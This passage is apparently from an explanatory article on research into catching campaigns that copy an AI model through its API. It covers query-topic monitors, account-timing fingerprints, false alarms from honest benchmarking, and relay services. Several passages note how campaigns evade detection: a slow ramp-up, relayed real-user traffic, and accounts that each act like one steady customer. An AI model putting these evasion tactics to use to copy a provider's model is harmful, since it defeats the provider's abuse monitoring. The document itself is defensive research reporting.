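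Examining up to 20 groups instead of one largely solved the search problem for plain campaigns, but only with a threshold no provider could have known in advance. With thresholds set from past data, the false alarm rate rose to at least 5 percent.

A campaign that grows gradually is harder to detect at any scale, because the monitor's baseline for normal use comes from recent weeks. If those weeks already contain some copying, more of it looks normal. In the final test, a slow start cut the direction-only version's detection rate from 98 to 32 percent and another version's to zero. Keeping a fixed set of older reference weeks helps somewhat. In an earlier test, this raised detection from 12 to 44 percent, but with false alarms in 5.2 percent of weeks.

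Honest benchmarking can also set off the monitor. Companies often run a standard set of questions through a model before they buy it or after an update, and the queries of a customer measuring the model's skill at mathematics look the same as those of a rival copying it. When Khilar simulated a customer sending a public mathematics test from ten accounts, the direction-only version flagged the customer every time. With three accounts, that version flagged the customer 34 percent of the time, but another version still did so 88 percent of the time.

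This kind of monitoring may not detect relay services. Their requests come from real users, so a relay that also collects the answers for training has a ready supply of natural prompts. Khilar cites a relay from Anthropic's disclosures that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. If an account's traffic matches that of the people behind it, the α/π limit applies, and no test of the queries can help much. But a relay that mixes many people's conversations in one account might still produce odd combinations of topics. Khilar did not simulate relays, so nobody has measured how odd their traffic looks.

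### From a few known accounts to the rest

Finding a campaign becomes much easier once the provider knows some of its accounts. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, Khilar started with 15 of the 50 planted accounts and added the 50 accounts whose topic shifts most resembled theirs. This recovered 96 to 100 percent of the campaign, even when the planted accounts made up 0.5 percent of the population. The provider can search for topic shifts in the same direction as those of the known accounts, so it no longer matters that a class of students stands out more than the campaign.

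The result assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds, so a real search would do worse. It would also catch innocent accounts, at least 15 of the final 65 if all 50 additions were new.

Metadata, which helped Anthropic trace one of the February campaigns to MiniMax, can identify the first few accounts in a campaign. A shared payment card might expose 15 accounts, and their queries could then lead to others that were paid for separately. Investigators can also start with queries and then check metadata. When an early version of Khilar's monitor raised an alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. Banning the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign's accounts active, but checking their payment records first could help investigators find more of them.

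The timing of requests can extend the list further. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. Copying software usually runs a fixed number of workers, each of which waits for one answer before sending its next request, often from a different account. So if eight workers share 40 accounts, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one goes idle, another soon starts.

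Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of busy accounts by the sum of the accounts' separate variances. For 40 unrelated customers, the ratio is 1. For eight workers who choose accounts at random and are each busy 80 percent of the time, it is

(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8/40) ≈ 0.2

Given 20 percent of a group's accounts, this method ranked the remaining accounts within 20 minutes by how likely they were to belong to the group. Khilar tested it on a live system and on simulated groups added to real logs from a public AI platform with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. For four common ways of dividing requests among accounts, a randomly chosen member ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92 to 100 percent of the time. Other arrangements were harder to trace, and a campaign leaves no timing pattern if each of its accounts behaves like one steady customer.

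Even a good ranking is a poor basis for automatic bans. At 95 percent, an average campaign account still ranks below 5 percent of the outsiders, or 150 accounts on a platform with 3,000 outsiders. The provider needs other evidence, such as payment records or the prompts themselves, to decide which of the highest-ranked accounts to close.

Timing also shows that accounts share software, but not why. Of the four arrangements, the easiest to trace was a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. In the platform's real logs, Khilar found 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. Random assignment would have given most accounts between about 160 and 214. A single program was almost certainly assigning requests to the accounts in turn, but Khilar could not tell who ran it, and sharing accounts this way may have been legitimate.

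If there are ten honest groups like this for every campaign, only one in 11 alarms will involve copying. Starting with accounts already suspected for another reason largely avoids this problem, because most honest groups never come under suspicion.

Khilar's October paper also simulated an experiment in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether the group's work moves to other accounts. In the simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work, as long as some of the campaign's accounts had not been slowed down. But it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time, and it took 12 weeks.

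Restricted access makes it easier to tell honest groups of accounts from dishonest ones, because the provider records each account's organisation during vetting. If ten accounts at one approved security firm suddenly send the same set of test questions, the provider can ask the firm why. If ten accounts at ten unrelated firms do so, someone may have hijacked the accounts, or the firms may all be trying the same new benchmark.
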